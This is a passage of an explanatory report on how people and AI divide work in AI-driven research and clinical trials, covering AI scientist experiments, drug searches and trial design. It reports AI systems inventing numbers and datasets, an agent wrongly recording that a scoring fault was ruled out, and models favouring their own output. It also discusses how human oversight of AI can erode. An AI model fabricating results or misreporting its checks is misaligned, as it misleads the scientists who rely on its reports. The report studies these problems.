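No live person took part in the experiment. The researchers wrote the interventions in advance, so the experiment measures how much good advice helps at each stage, but a real scientist might not think of that advice in time. Someone who had to approve 23 stages might also get bored and stop reading by the tenth, or might notice a problem the researchers hadn't anticipated.

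The scores may be unreliable because an AI probably gave all of them. The paper does not name the judge, but in the cross-validation example the scores came from the system's own quality check. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models judge 70 research proposals from student teams. GPT-4.1's scores were close to the human ones on average, but it often disagreed with the human reviewers about which proposal was better, and it favoured proposals written with AI help while they did not.

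Luck also played a part, because each mode had only one run per topic. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues let the automatic system try each topic three times and kept the best paper. Those papers averaged 5.62, higher than any mode in the table except CoPilot. They warn against comparing the two tests directly, but anyone who can afford more attempts, at $3 to $15 each, and can tell which is best may get some of the benefit of guidance.

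A larger test on 25 topics covered only the experiments and their analysis. In that test, the choice of software affected scores more than human guidance did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic mode scored 0.596 and CoPilot, the mode with human guidance, scored 0.648. A newer version of Sakana's AI Scientist, running on the same model, scored 0.419.

### Human involvement in accepted papers

At Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, AI agents were the main authors and also reviewed the papers. The organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) that they asked authors to estimate how much of the work AI had done at four stages: hypothesis, experiment, analysis and writing. By these estimates, AI did at least 95 percent of the work at every stage in 23.3 percent of the 253 complete submissions,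 but in only 14.9 percent of the 48 accepted papers.

These shares correspond to about 59 fully AI-driven submissions, of which the conference accepted 7, or roughly 12 percent. It accepted roughly 21 percent of the other papers. With so few papers, a gap this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten.

Even a firm gap would be only a correlation, because the authors decided how much work to give AI. A group with a strong idea may have kept control of the hypothesis, and reviewers may have accepted the paper because of the idea. Someone curious about what a model would produce unaided may have submitted the result without caring much about its quality. So adding a person to a rejected paper might not have saved it. The authors also reported AI's share of the work themselves, and few people could say reliably whether AI had done 90 or 95 percent of an analysis. Three AI reviewers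 scored every paper, and human experts saw only the 79 with the highest scores.

Another comparison from the conference points the other way. Papers in which AI did more than half of the work at every stage made up nearly the same share of submissions (56.7 percent) as of accepted papers (55.3 percent). If human involvement helped, the benefit seems to have come from having a little rather than almost none. That would make sense if a small amount of checking removed the worst faults. An automatic search found at least one suspicious reference in more than half of the submissions, and an author could have found many of these in an afternoon.

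### Judgment at turning points

The cross-validation example depended on someone asking whether an experiment could answer its question. In *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make such judgments themselves. For about six months, senior researchers ran AI agents on 26 projects in fields from robotics to earth science, reviewing the work several times a day and correcting the agents' plans. The team turned 248 of these corrections into test cases. In each case, the model gets the project's files from just before the correction and has to choose between the agent's original plan and the corrected one.

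In one project, a small language model scored zero on three groups of programming tasks. The agent planned to repeat the test with a larger model because it had written in its notes that a scoring fault was ruled out, but the senior researcher kept the small model. A later audit found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's text, and regrading found 70 correct answers out of 480. In another project, an agent fitting a simulation of cloth set four of the six parameters to zero and repeated this choice in run after run until it treated the choice as a rule.

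Random guessing would pick the corrected plan half of the time. Thirteen doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who had never seen the projects picked it 73.4 percent of the time. At medium reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra picked it in 59.5 percent of cases, and the other four models in 29 to 39 percent. The best result for any model at any setting was 63.5 percent, also from GPT-6 Astra.

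All five models did better when they saw only the two plans, averaging 55.8 percent without the project's files and 39.2 percent with them. The files contain the earlier agent's mistaken explanations as well as its data, and the models often accepted the explanations. Asking the models to reconsider their choices helped only the first time. In the first review, the five models together corrected 422 wrong choices and changed 302 right ones to wrong. In the second, they corrected 264 and changed 305 to wrong.

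This is good evidence that models can fail to recognise a lead scientist's correction even when they are shown it. It does not show how often their judgment is worse in general. Sun and colleagues kept mostly cases on which the models' answers had varied, which removes decisions that every model gets right. They also began with human corrections and left out any they could not link to an error by the agent. The benchmark therefore has no cases in which the agent was right and the senior researcher misdirected the project, though this presumably happens.

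The students and postdocs could ask an AI assistant to explain the files, so their score of 73.4 percent measures people working with AI. The default assistant was one of the weaker models, which scored 29.2 percent at medium effort when it chose alone. The combined result looks more like synergy than most of the medical results do, although the choice of cases probably exaggerates it. Even with this help, the newcomers disagreed with the corrected plan in more than a quarter of the cases.

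Newer models still show some of these weaknesses. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, much as the models in the other test preferred the AI's original plan.

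Epoch's employees set the standard and graded the work, and they may value qualities that another organisation would not. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. An employer might reasonably accept work at 82 percent of the usual standard if it costs far less, provided somebody can identify what is missing.

### Who did what in two drug searches

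Laboratory research involves steps that no benchmark of this kind includes. On May 19, 2026, *Nature* published two papers on AI systems that proposed drugs, and the division of labour was similar in both.

Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It read the literature and proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away waste. It then suggested drugs that might do this and experiments to test them. Co-Scientist, from Google, generates hypotheses and ranks them in a tournament where its agents argue for and against each one. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) used it to find existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

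| Step | Robin | Co-Scientist on leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People, who also supplied a list of 2,300 approved drugs |
| Proposing hypotheses | Robin | Co-Scientist |
| Ranking them | Robin | Co-Scientist, after which cancer specialists picked 5 of the top 30 |
| Bench work | People | People |
| Interpreting results | Robin, with human analysts confirming its conclusions | People, with Co-Scientist suggesting which patients might benefit |

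Robin did more of the work itself. One of its agents analysed the laboratory measurements, and human analysts reached the same conclusions from the same data, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Yet Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2026) call the approach "semi-autonomous" in *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery*. People ran each experiment and gave Robin the results so that it could plan the next one.

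Dnews' *Γιατί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη δεν μπορεί να κάνει καλή επιστήμη* reports the team's estimate that this was about 200 times faster than a conventional project. The estimate almost certainly excludes laboratory work, because if that work took even a twentieth of a conventional project's time and went no faster than before, Amdahl's law means the whole project could be at most 20 times faster.

The specialists' contribution to the leukaemia search is harder to assess. Of the five drugs they picked, three slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. Nobody tested the other 25, or five drawn at random, so we cannot tell whether the specialists chose better than Co-Scientist's own ranking would have. In a second search, Co-Scientist had to find drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer and received no human feedback during the search. Experts tested its top three in the laboratory, and one,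 KIRA6, worked. In one type of leukaemia cell, it took effect at an eighteenth of the dose needed to affect the non-cancerous cells. The first search had a higher success rate, but the second was harder, and both samples are tiny.

Choosing the question can help an AI system more than it seems to. In another test, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how a family of mobile DNA elements, some of which carry genes for antibiotic resistance, had spread across many species of bacteria. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis was that the elements attach to the tails of different viruses. The researchers had already found this but not yet published it. Dnews reports that the work took them nearly ten years. The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew that the question had an answer and roughly which facts mattered. A scientist who starts without that knowledge may spend years on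 questions that lead nowhere.

Both projects needed people to get their results, at least for the lab work. Neither has produced a treatment yet. Gottweis and colleagues describe their cell experiments as a check on whether the ideas are viable, and Robin's developers, quoted in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, accept that their drug needs further validation. The systems also used models that are now old. Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia. A similar project today might leave people less to do at the ranking stage.

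### How far people guided Anthropic's search

Outsiders usually have to rely on a company's own account of who did what. Anthropic's enzyme search led to a dispute over this because the company says its scientists gave only high-level direction.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre does not allege deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic responds in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

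That answer addresses whether the idea leaked. Even if it is entirely correct, people could still have steered the search. There may have been neither a leak nor steering, since the DNA databases are public and two groups studying the same family of enzymes could notice the same row of repeats. But somebody had already told the agents to look at that family, reverse transcriptases, which excluded the great majority of known proteins. Whether this counts as high-level direction depends on how important one thinks the choice was.

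The company could largely settle the question of steering by publishing every prompt and message, as the X-ray experiments did by keeping a full record of what each participant contributed. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar proposal for AI research in general in Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, where he calls for journals to inspect the logs and code behind a paper as well as the paper itself.

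### Which contributions are shrinking

In these projects, people did physical work, judged what mattered, corrected errors and took responsibility for the work. AI is taking over these roles at very different rates.

Physical work has changed least so far. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, in which 54 percent saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and 1 percent in the laboratory. Companies are trying to automate more laboratory work. In March, Ginkgo Bioworks opened a service that takes a protocol in plain language and runs the experiment on automated equipment, and Parallel Bio is building a laboratory where robots will pipette around the clock. Robots will probably take over standard procedures first, and surgery on animals or work in a rainforest much later.

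For now, AI may increase the demand for people to do bench work. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If machines did half of all bench work but the number of experiments doubled, people would have as much bench work as before.

People's role in judging what matters is shrinking, starting with the smaller decisions. AI can often suggest a sensible next step. In Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Stephen Francis, a neuroscientist who studies brain cancer and had early access to Anthropic's research workbench, says the tool often lists the three analyses Francis already had in mind and adds a couple more. AI plays a smaller part in choosing specific questions. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819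 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose broad directions, but when they worked on a specific question, they usually brought the question themselves and asked for criticism or refinement.

This shows how scientists divide the work, and they may keep the choice of question out of habit or because they enjoy it. People chose the question in both drug searches and in the enzyme project, so these projects don't show how well an AI system would have chosen. The results on turning points are more direct. GPT-6 Astra was right in 72 percent of the cases that involved noticing a suspicious result, but in only 55 percent of those that involved keeping an experiment on its intended question.

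Error correction has two parts, and only one is clearly disappearing as a human task. Software can already compare every number in a paper with the experiment's records and look up every reference. When Liu and colleagues switched off their system's check for invented numbers, the count of acceptable papers rose from three to five out of ten, but three of those five contained numbers that no experiment had produced. Undark describes two other systems that sometimes made up a dataset and reported results as if they came from the real one.

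Errors of meaning are harder for software to catch, because an experiment can be worthless even when every number is genuine, as with the eight identical zeros. Better models will catch more of these errors too. But the amount of work to check is also growing, and the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey reported a substantial need for verification. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for greater expertise. In the other two thirds, some of the output may have been good enough, some may have been checked elsewhere and some may not have been checked at all.

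People remain just as responsible for research as AI gets better at doing it. Ai2, a nonprofit institute that builds open AI models, based *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* on interviews with 17 researchers. Correct answers were not enough for these researchers, who also wanted to be able to check how an agent had worked, protect private data, recognise bias, see what the agent had done and know who would take responsibility for the findings.

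They agreed much less about which tasks to hand over. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), a biologist refused to use AI for research ideas, while an anthropologist was happy to automate routine descriptions of methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but had doubts about using AI to review other people's. Seventeen volunteers from an existing network cannot represent science as a whole, and Ai2 does not claim that they do. Their preferences mostly reflect the value they place on participation and control, and are no evidence that the research would be worse without them.

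The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* summarises an essay that warns of a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is clearly responsible for an error or a fabricated result that harms someone. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, the industry group behind the survey of 300 leaders, told R&D World that drug companies send nothing from a model to a regulator until a person has looked at it. This rule makes it clear who is responsible, but it protects patients only if that person can still recognise a bad analysis.

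Some scientists Ai2 interviewed were worried about losing this ability. One early-career biologist was deliberately using less AI while learning skills to pass on to future students. An experienced researcher who automates a familiar procedure can still tell when it has gone wrong, but a trainee who does the same may never learn to.

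## Clinical trials: human participants, human staff and AI

The AI drug searches reported in *Nature* in May ended with experiments on cells. Before doctors can prescribe such a drug, researchers have to test it in clinical trials, which are experiments on people. In early trials, researchers give the drug to a few volunteers to learn how it behaves in the body. In phase III trials, usually the last before approval, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the new drug or a comparison group and record what happens to them.

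AI affects the two groups of people in a clinical trial differently. Participants take the drug, while staff recruit them, measure their health, read their scans and judge whether the drug worked. An AI system that reads scans more accurately than a radiologist could replace the radiologist, but greater skill would not let it replace a participant, whose role is to show how a human body responds to the drug.

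### Would better drugs make trials short?

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so only a huge trial can show that patients are better off with it. Drugs that work very well get approved faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. If AI designs drugs with large, obvious benefits, he expects delays of about a year per drug.

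Amodei repeated the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, saying he expected trials to go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to reform trials, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She quotes Amodei as predicting in the interview that trials would take one year. In the transcript, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, supposes this, but the figure in Amodei's essay is close enough for her criticism to apply.

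Teslo separates the chance that a trial succeeds from the time it takes. Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter trials prove safe and effective, and AI may well raise that share. But a better drug does not make it faster to recruit patients at ten hospitals, and side effects still take just as long to develop.

Teslo distinguishes two functions of trials in reply to the possible objection that a trial would become a formality if the drug were almost certain to work. Late trials mostly *validate* a drug, by confirming that it works and is safe, while early ones are mostly for *learning* how the drug and the disease behave in people. AI systems for drug development have trained mainly on data from cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to human biology. To predict a trial's result with near certainty, they would need far more data from people, which come from trials. Martin Borch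 Jensen, who founded a biotechnology company, similarly argues in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* that AI will be held back on questions that need data nobody can produce in bulk.

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after the menopause. Rats without ovaries lose bone in much the same way and predict drug effects so well that 83.7 percent of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. Yet Teslo counts only two drugs in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent even among high-risk patients, so a Phase III trial typically enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

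This is good evidence that a high success rate does not make trials short. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's argument, which is about drugs with large effects, because a drug can be very likely to succeed in its trial and still prevent only a modest share of fractures.

### What a better drug does to a trial

Suppose 4 percent of untreated patients have a fracture within three years and a new drug cuts this to 2.8 percent. The researchers want a 90 percent chance of detecting a benefit of this size, which statisticians call 90 percent power. They also accept a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when the drug does nothing. Each arm of the trial, meaning each of the two groups, then needs about

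n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients with a fracture in the two groups, and the numbers 1.96 and 1.28 correspond to the 5 percent level and the 90 percent power. This comes to about 4,800 people per arm. If the drug instead cuts fractures to 1.6 percent, the gap between the groups doubles and the trial needs only about 1,000 per arm.

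| Trial | Fractures in comparison group | Fractures with new drug | Follow-up | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest drug | 4% | 2.8% | 3 years | 4,800 |
| Better drug | 4% | 1.6% | 3 years | 1,000 |
| Better drug, compared with an existing drug | 2.8% | 1.6% | 3 years | 3,100 |
| Better drug, shorter trial | 1.33% | 0.53% | 1 year | 3,000 |

Amodei is therefore right that better drugs allow smaller trials, which are cheaper and quicker to recruit for. But the researchers still have to follow each participant for three years.

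Trials could save time by enrolling more people. If fractures happened at an even rate, a one-year trial of the better drug would need about 3,000 people per arm. A similar effect helped the COVID vaccine trials, because enough volunteers caught the disease within months during the pandemic. But the osteoporosis calculation assumes that the drug protects bone from the first day, and a one-year trial cannot reveal harm that appears in the third year.

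Existing treatments also make trials larger. If the comparison group takes a drug that already cuts the fracture rate to 2.8 percent, a trial of a better drug needs about three times as many participants as it would if the comparison group took nothing. Mary Bouxsein, a Harvard professor of orthopaedic surgery, warned about this problem in 2008, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis*.

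A small trial can also miss a dangerous side effect. If a drug causes a stroke in one patient in 1,000, an arm of 1,000 people has a 63 percent chance of including at least one such stroke, and an arm of 4,800 has a 99 percent chance. Even the larger arm may be too small to show that the drug is the cause, since some older patients have strokes anyway. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib met its goals for effectiveness in a programme with more than 16,000 women, but the company abandoned it after a later analysis found an increased risk of stroke. If an AI system designed drugs with strong effects, large trials would still be needed to check for rare harms unless the system could also rule them out.

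### Measuring bone instead of waiting for fractures

Researchers can shorten a trial more directly by changing its endpoint, the outcome used to judge the treatment. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier, measurable sign that predicts the outcome patients care about. On December 19, 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted hip bone density as a surrogate for fractures in trials with post-menopausal women at risk of fracture. Companies can now measure how much a drug changes bone density over 24 months.

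The Institute for Progress cites estimates that such trials would need 500 to 1,000 patients and could cost less than $100 million. It also cites a duration of under 18 months, which looks too optimistic given the FDA's 24-month measurement. Even so, the new endpoint achieves much of what Teslo wanted, and it came from old trial data and a regulator's decision.

The decision came 12 years after the project to obtain it began. Doctors had measured bone density since the 1980s, and the necessary data already existed, but they were scattered among companies and research groups. Bouxsein and other academics had to collect records from more than 150,000 participants in 50 trials, on a budget of about $2 million. AI might have sped up the analysis, but it would have helped less with the legal negotiations over access to the data. New trials can be short partly because those participants spent years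 in earlier ones.

A surrogate can also mislead. In an earlier trial, fluoride increased bone density but did not reduce fractures, because it had changed the chemistry of the bone, making it denser but more brittle. Most osteoporosis drugs work differently, and today's animal tests would probably reveal the problem, but a drug with a new mechanism could fail in a way that nobody thought to test for.

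Few other diseases have a good surrogate. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment than solid tumours. Regulators usually accept short-term surrogates for blood cancers, but do so only about half the time for solid tumours. If AI produces many promising drugs while trials stay slow, companies may concentrate on diseases whose outcomes they can measure quickly. Trials of a drug against ageing might take decades to produce results, however well an AI system had designed the drug.

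### Forecasting what would happen without the drug

AI can also reduce the number of participants a trial needs by forecasting how each would fare without the drug. Drug developers often call such a forecast a digital twin. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Yang, 2026) describes a method in which researchers train a model on patients from earlier trials who did not receive the drug, then freeze it. The model forecasts each new participant's outcome from their age, test results and other information collected at the start. At the end of the trial, statisticians account for these forecasts when comparing participants who received the drug with those who did not.

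Comparing each patient's result with a model's prediction helps because patients decline at different rates even without treatment, and this variation can hide a drug's effect. Suppose one person with Alzheimer's disease loses 8 points on a memory test and another loses 3. If the model had predicted losses of 10 and 3, the first person did 2 points better than predicted, while the second matched the prediction.

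For a continuous outcome such as a test score, the number of participants needed shrinks by a factor of roughly

1 − ρ²,

where ρ is the correlation between forecasts and actual outcomes within each group. A trial that needs 1,000 people without forecasts needs 840 if the correlation is 0.4, and 360 if it is 0.8. The method's inventors, in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020), derived limits on the variance that let researchers plan a smaller trial in advance.

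The gains so far are closer to the low end. Brown (2026), in *Prognostic Adjustment & Other Digital Twin Methods for Improving Trial Efficiency*, reports a test at the drug company Biogen on an Alzheimer's trial whose data had not been used to build its models. A combination of six statistical and machine-learning methods would have cut the number of participants by 19.7 percent. A simpler regression would have cut it by 18.6 percent, and adjusting for one memory score from the start of the trial would have cut it by 14.2 percent. A large neural network did worse than the simpler options. *On the relevance of prognostic information for clinical trials* (2021) concludes that the reduction in variability may often be too small to matter in practice.

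Forecasts help even less when the outcome is rare. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) extends the method to yes-or-no outcomes such as fractures. Suppose half of the patients have a 6 percent risk of fracture and the other half 2 percent. Even a model that predicted every patient's risk exactly would explain only about 1 percent of the variation in who breaks a bone, because most of it depends on who happens to fall. The trial would need only about 1 percent fewer patients.

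The same model would be more useful for deciding whom to recruit. If researchers enrolled only patients with an 8 percent risk and the modest drug again prevented 30 percent of fractures, they would need about 2,300 people per arm instead of 4,800. However, doctors would learn less about patients at lower risk.

### Why a forecast cannot test a new drug

The model learned from people who did not take the drug, so it has no information about the drug's effects. This is a minor problem in a randomised trial. A poor forecast makes the comparison less precise but does not favour either group, because participants were assigned at random and the forecasts used information collected before assignment.

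The risk is much greater if researchers drop the comparison group and use the forecasts in its place. They would then estimate the drug's effect as the average of

actual outcome − forecast outcome

among treated patients. Suppose patients in earlier trials lost an average of 5 points on a memory test, but ordinary care has since improved and untreated patients now lose 4. Patients who take a useless new drug will also lose 4 points. The forecast is still 5, so the drug appears to save a point. With a real comparison group, both groups lose 4 points and the false benefit disappears. Yang points out that without such a group, the trial's own data cannot reveal the error. A more powerful model trained on the same old records would probably make it too.

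A company can go further and simulate the whole trial, generating both the patients and their outcomes. Researchers can plan a real trial by running the simulation thousands of times to see how often a trial of a given size would detect a given benefit, or what would happen if a fifth of the participants dropped out. But somebody has to supply the drug's effect. If they assume that a drug prevents 30 percent of fractures, the simulated trials will show a reduction of about 30 percent. A simulation based on the assumption that denser bones always break less often would have wrongly predicted that fluoride, which increases bone density, prevents fractures.

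The assumption may be reasonable for a close relative of an existing drug, because researchers already have data on people who took similar drugs. Amodei also suggests that AI could build simulations accurate enough to reduce the number of trials. Researchers would have to test such a simulation by comparing its predictions with the results of many new drugs in people. Participants are therefore needed for the result at least until researchers have that data. This need could eventually fade, as the transitional view predicts, but better reasoning will not end it without the data.

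### What regulators accept

Regulators are most comfortable with forecasts that only make a randomised comparison more precise. In its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which regulates drugs in the European Union, accepts a version of the method from the company Unlearn for Phase II and III trials with continuous outcomes. Companies may use it to plan smaller trials if they allow for forecasts that do worse than expected, but the trial must still be large enough for its other purposes, such as collecting safety data. The opinion does not endorse any particular model's forecasts or cover yes-or-no outcomes such as fractures.

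The US FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) recommends adjusting for characteristics that strongly predict the outcome, and allows researchers to use earlier studies to combine several of these characteristics into one index. This supports the general approach, but the guidance expressly leaves out machine-learning methods.

Neither the FDA nor the EMA has given general approval to replacing the comparison group or simulating the whole trial. According to Yang, draft FDA guidance from 2025 ties the evidence a company must provide to how much a decision depends on the model and how serious a mistake would be. The two agencies issued joint principles for AI in drug development in 2026. Neither document endorses a particular use of digital twins. Under the draft guidance's approach, a company would need very strong evidence to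 win approval using forecasts in place of a comparison group, while a company that simulates a trial to choose its size takes most of the risk itself. Brown suggests that the riskier methods currently suit early trials, internal decisions, or cases where a placebo group is difficult or impossible to arrange.

### Letting AI decide when a second person looks

The case for keeping staff depends more on how well they do their jobs. In *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*, Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could safely take over part of radiologists' work scoring X-rays. The X-rays came from two Novartis trials of secukinumab, a drug for an inflammatory disease of the spine. Radiologists score 24 corners of the vertebrae from 0 (normal) to 3 (fused to the next vertebra) and add up the scores. Usually two radiologists score every patient, and if their scores differ too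 much, the case goes to arbitration, a further reading to settle it.

The researchers compared this with two other arrangements. In one, AI replaced the second radiologist, and its score counted towards the final result. In the other, AI was a supporting reader, and its score did not count towards the result. If the AI's score agreed with the first radiologist's, the radiologist's score stood; otherwise, a second radiologist read the X-rays.

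| | Two radiologists | AI replaces one | AI as supporting reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a second radiologist | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Patients who need arbitration | 49% | 60% | 39% |
| Whose scores count | Radiologists' | Radiologists' and AI's | Radiologists' |

Both AI arrangements saved work. Which is cheaper depends on the cost of arbitration, which may require a more experienced reader. Replacing a radiologist with AI is cheaper until arbitration costs about three times as much as an ordinary reading. Above that, using AI as a supporting reader is cheaper.

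The AI was only moderately accurate, and Chen and colleagues also tried two deliberately bad models, one that guessed every score at random and one that scored every corner as 0. With the trained model, all three arrangements gave an average damage score of about 10. With random guesses, the average rose to 18.9 when the AI's score counted. This is about as expected, since a random guesser's total averages 36, and averaging that with two radiologists' scores of 10 gives nearly 19. As a supporting reader, the random model had little effect on the scores, but it disagreed with the radiologists so often that the work cost as much as having two of them read everything.

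Using the AI only as a supporting reader also worked better with new patients. The second trial enrolled people with much milder disease, on whom the AI had not trained. In the group that received the drug, the average score at the start was 0.74 in the original trial, 1.18 when the AI's score counted and 0.73 when the AI served only as a supporting reader.

These results support limiting what a mistaken AI can do, but they do not establish that the supporting reader would preserve a trial's findings. Neither trial found a significant difference between the drug and the comparison group on this endpoint. This is unsurprising in the first trial, because patients who began on a placebo switched to the drug after 16 or 24 weeks, long before the two-year X-rays. All three arrangements also showed no clear difference, but that is easier to reproduce than a real effect because careless scoring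 tends to hide effects. The comparisons of treatment groups also appear to use only the trained model, so the tests with bad models cover only average scores and costs.

The arrangement is also weak against a model that scores everything as 0. Its scores will match those of any radiologist who overlooks early damage, which cancels the second reading that might have caught the mistake. In the second trial, more than 90 percent of patients had a total score of zero, so such a model would have appeared highly accurate while providing almost no check on the radiologist. One remedy is to send a random sample of the cases with matching scores to a second radiologist.

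The meta-analyses of human-AI teams mostly covered people who saw an AI's answer and then decided. Here the AI decides only whether to call in another person, so it has fewer ways to mislead anyone, provided the first radiologist does not see its score too early. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) found that the AI's answer raised clinicians' accuracy from 55.2 to 70.0 percent when the AI was right, but lowered it from 38.6 to 29.9 percent when the AI was wrong. A trial could avoid much of this risk by recording the radiologist's score before showing them the AI's.

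### Which outputs people should check

Buntz (2026) reports in *As the dream of the autonomous clinical trial dawns* that the average Phase III trial collected about 5.96 million data points in 2025, up from 3.56 million in 2020. Looking at each one for five seconds would take about 8,300 hours, or a year of full-time work for four to five people. A $500 million trial could afford to pay them, but this checking would achieve little because many errors appear only when someone compares different records. An agent from the company Medable, for example, can flag cases where a patient has started a new medicine but no recorded side effect explains it, and a person then investigates.

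In January 2026, researchers, regulators, companies and patient groups met at Duke University to discuss how to supervise such systems. The Duke Clinical Research Institute's report from the meeting, *AI in Clinical Development* (2026), concludes that human oversight is still necessary but that people cannot review every AI output at scale. It recommends matching the checks to the risk. Drafting a document needs only light checks. A system that informs how the trial runs needs focused testing of whatever matters most to the trial's quality. Systems that affect endpoints, conclusions about cause and effect, or decisions about patients need the strictest tests. Scoring the spinal X-rays would belong in this last group.

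The Duke Clinical Research Institute report also suggests that AI systems pass uncertain cases to people, and that supervisory AI agents monitor the main agents for declining quality. It warns that these supervisors could make the system more complicated and fragile, and calls for research on them. The supporting reader design is simpler, because any disagreement brings in a person and nobody has to trust the AI's estimate of its own reliability.

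Companies describe their current practice as stricter than this. Venu Mallarapu of eClinical Solutions, which makes software for trials, told Buntz that no agent acts without a person's approval, and that the system logs the person's decision and reasons. In a survey of 200 senior people in the industry, 63 percent said their organisations require human oversight. But people can give very different amounts of attention to what they approve. One of eClinical's tools converts trial data into a standard format and gives each conversion a confidence rating, so that staff can spend less time on those with high ratings. This is sensible if the ratings are accurate, but an error with a high rating will receive the least scrutiny.

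### Consent and responsibility

Some human roles in a trial do not depend on accuracy. The Declaration of Helsinki, a set of ethical principles adopted by the World Medical Association in 1964 and last revised in 2024, requires researchers to obtain free and informed consent from every participant who is able to give it. Researchers must explain the trial's aims, methods, risks and expected benefits. Participants can refuse or later withdraw without penalty. An independent ethics committee must approve the trial before it begins.

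Participants are therefore humans in the loop in the strict sense, since researchers cannot enrol them until they agree. Even a perfect forecast of who would agree could not replace asking them, as with the predicted election that Heidari and Mohseni describe. AI could still improve consent by explaining a trial in a patient's own language and answering questions late at night. It could also make consent worse, because a company that needs to fill a trial has a reason to prefer a persuasive system to an informative one.

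ICH E6(R3), an international clinical trial standard that regulators and industry completed in January 2025, allows the investigators who lead a trial at a hospital or clinic to delegate tasks. They remain responsible for those tasks and must supervise them in proportion to the risk. A qualified physician generally has overall responsibility for participants' medical care. The Declaration of Helsinki adds that responsibility for protecting participants never passes to the participants themselves, even though they have consented.

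An AI system could recommend a lower dose, but an investigator would have to be responsible for the decision. An investigator who signed every recommendation without reading it would not meet the duty to supervise. The physician might personally review every change of dose but only a sample of the appointment reminders, much as the Duke report recommends.

Better AI could make it harder to justify giving some trial participants a placebo or an older treatment. The Declaration generally requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one, and it restricts the use of placebos. If an AI system's drugs nearly always worked, patients might reasonably object to a 50% chance of not getting the next one. But without a comparison group, researchers couldn't be sure that the new drug worked too. They can already reduce this conflict by stopping a trial early if the benefit is overwhelming,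 as Teslo notes, or by moving the comparison group to the new drug after a few months, as in the first secukinumab trial. Both methods protect participants, but researchers learn less about long-term effects.

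## Can the person at the centre keep control?

The rules for clinical trials hold an investigator responsible for decisions that an AI system recommends. This protects patients only if the investigator can still tell a good recommendation from a bad one after approving hundreds of them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this ability declines with use, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, a person who stays in the loop to keep control may gradually lose it, even if their formal powers don't change.

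### How approving wears people down

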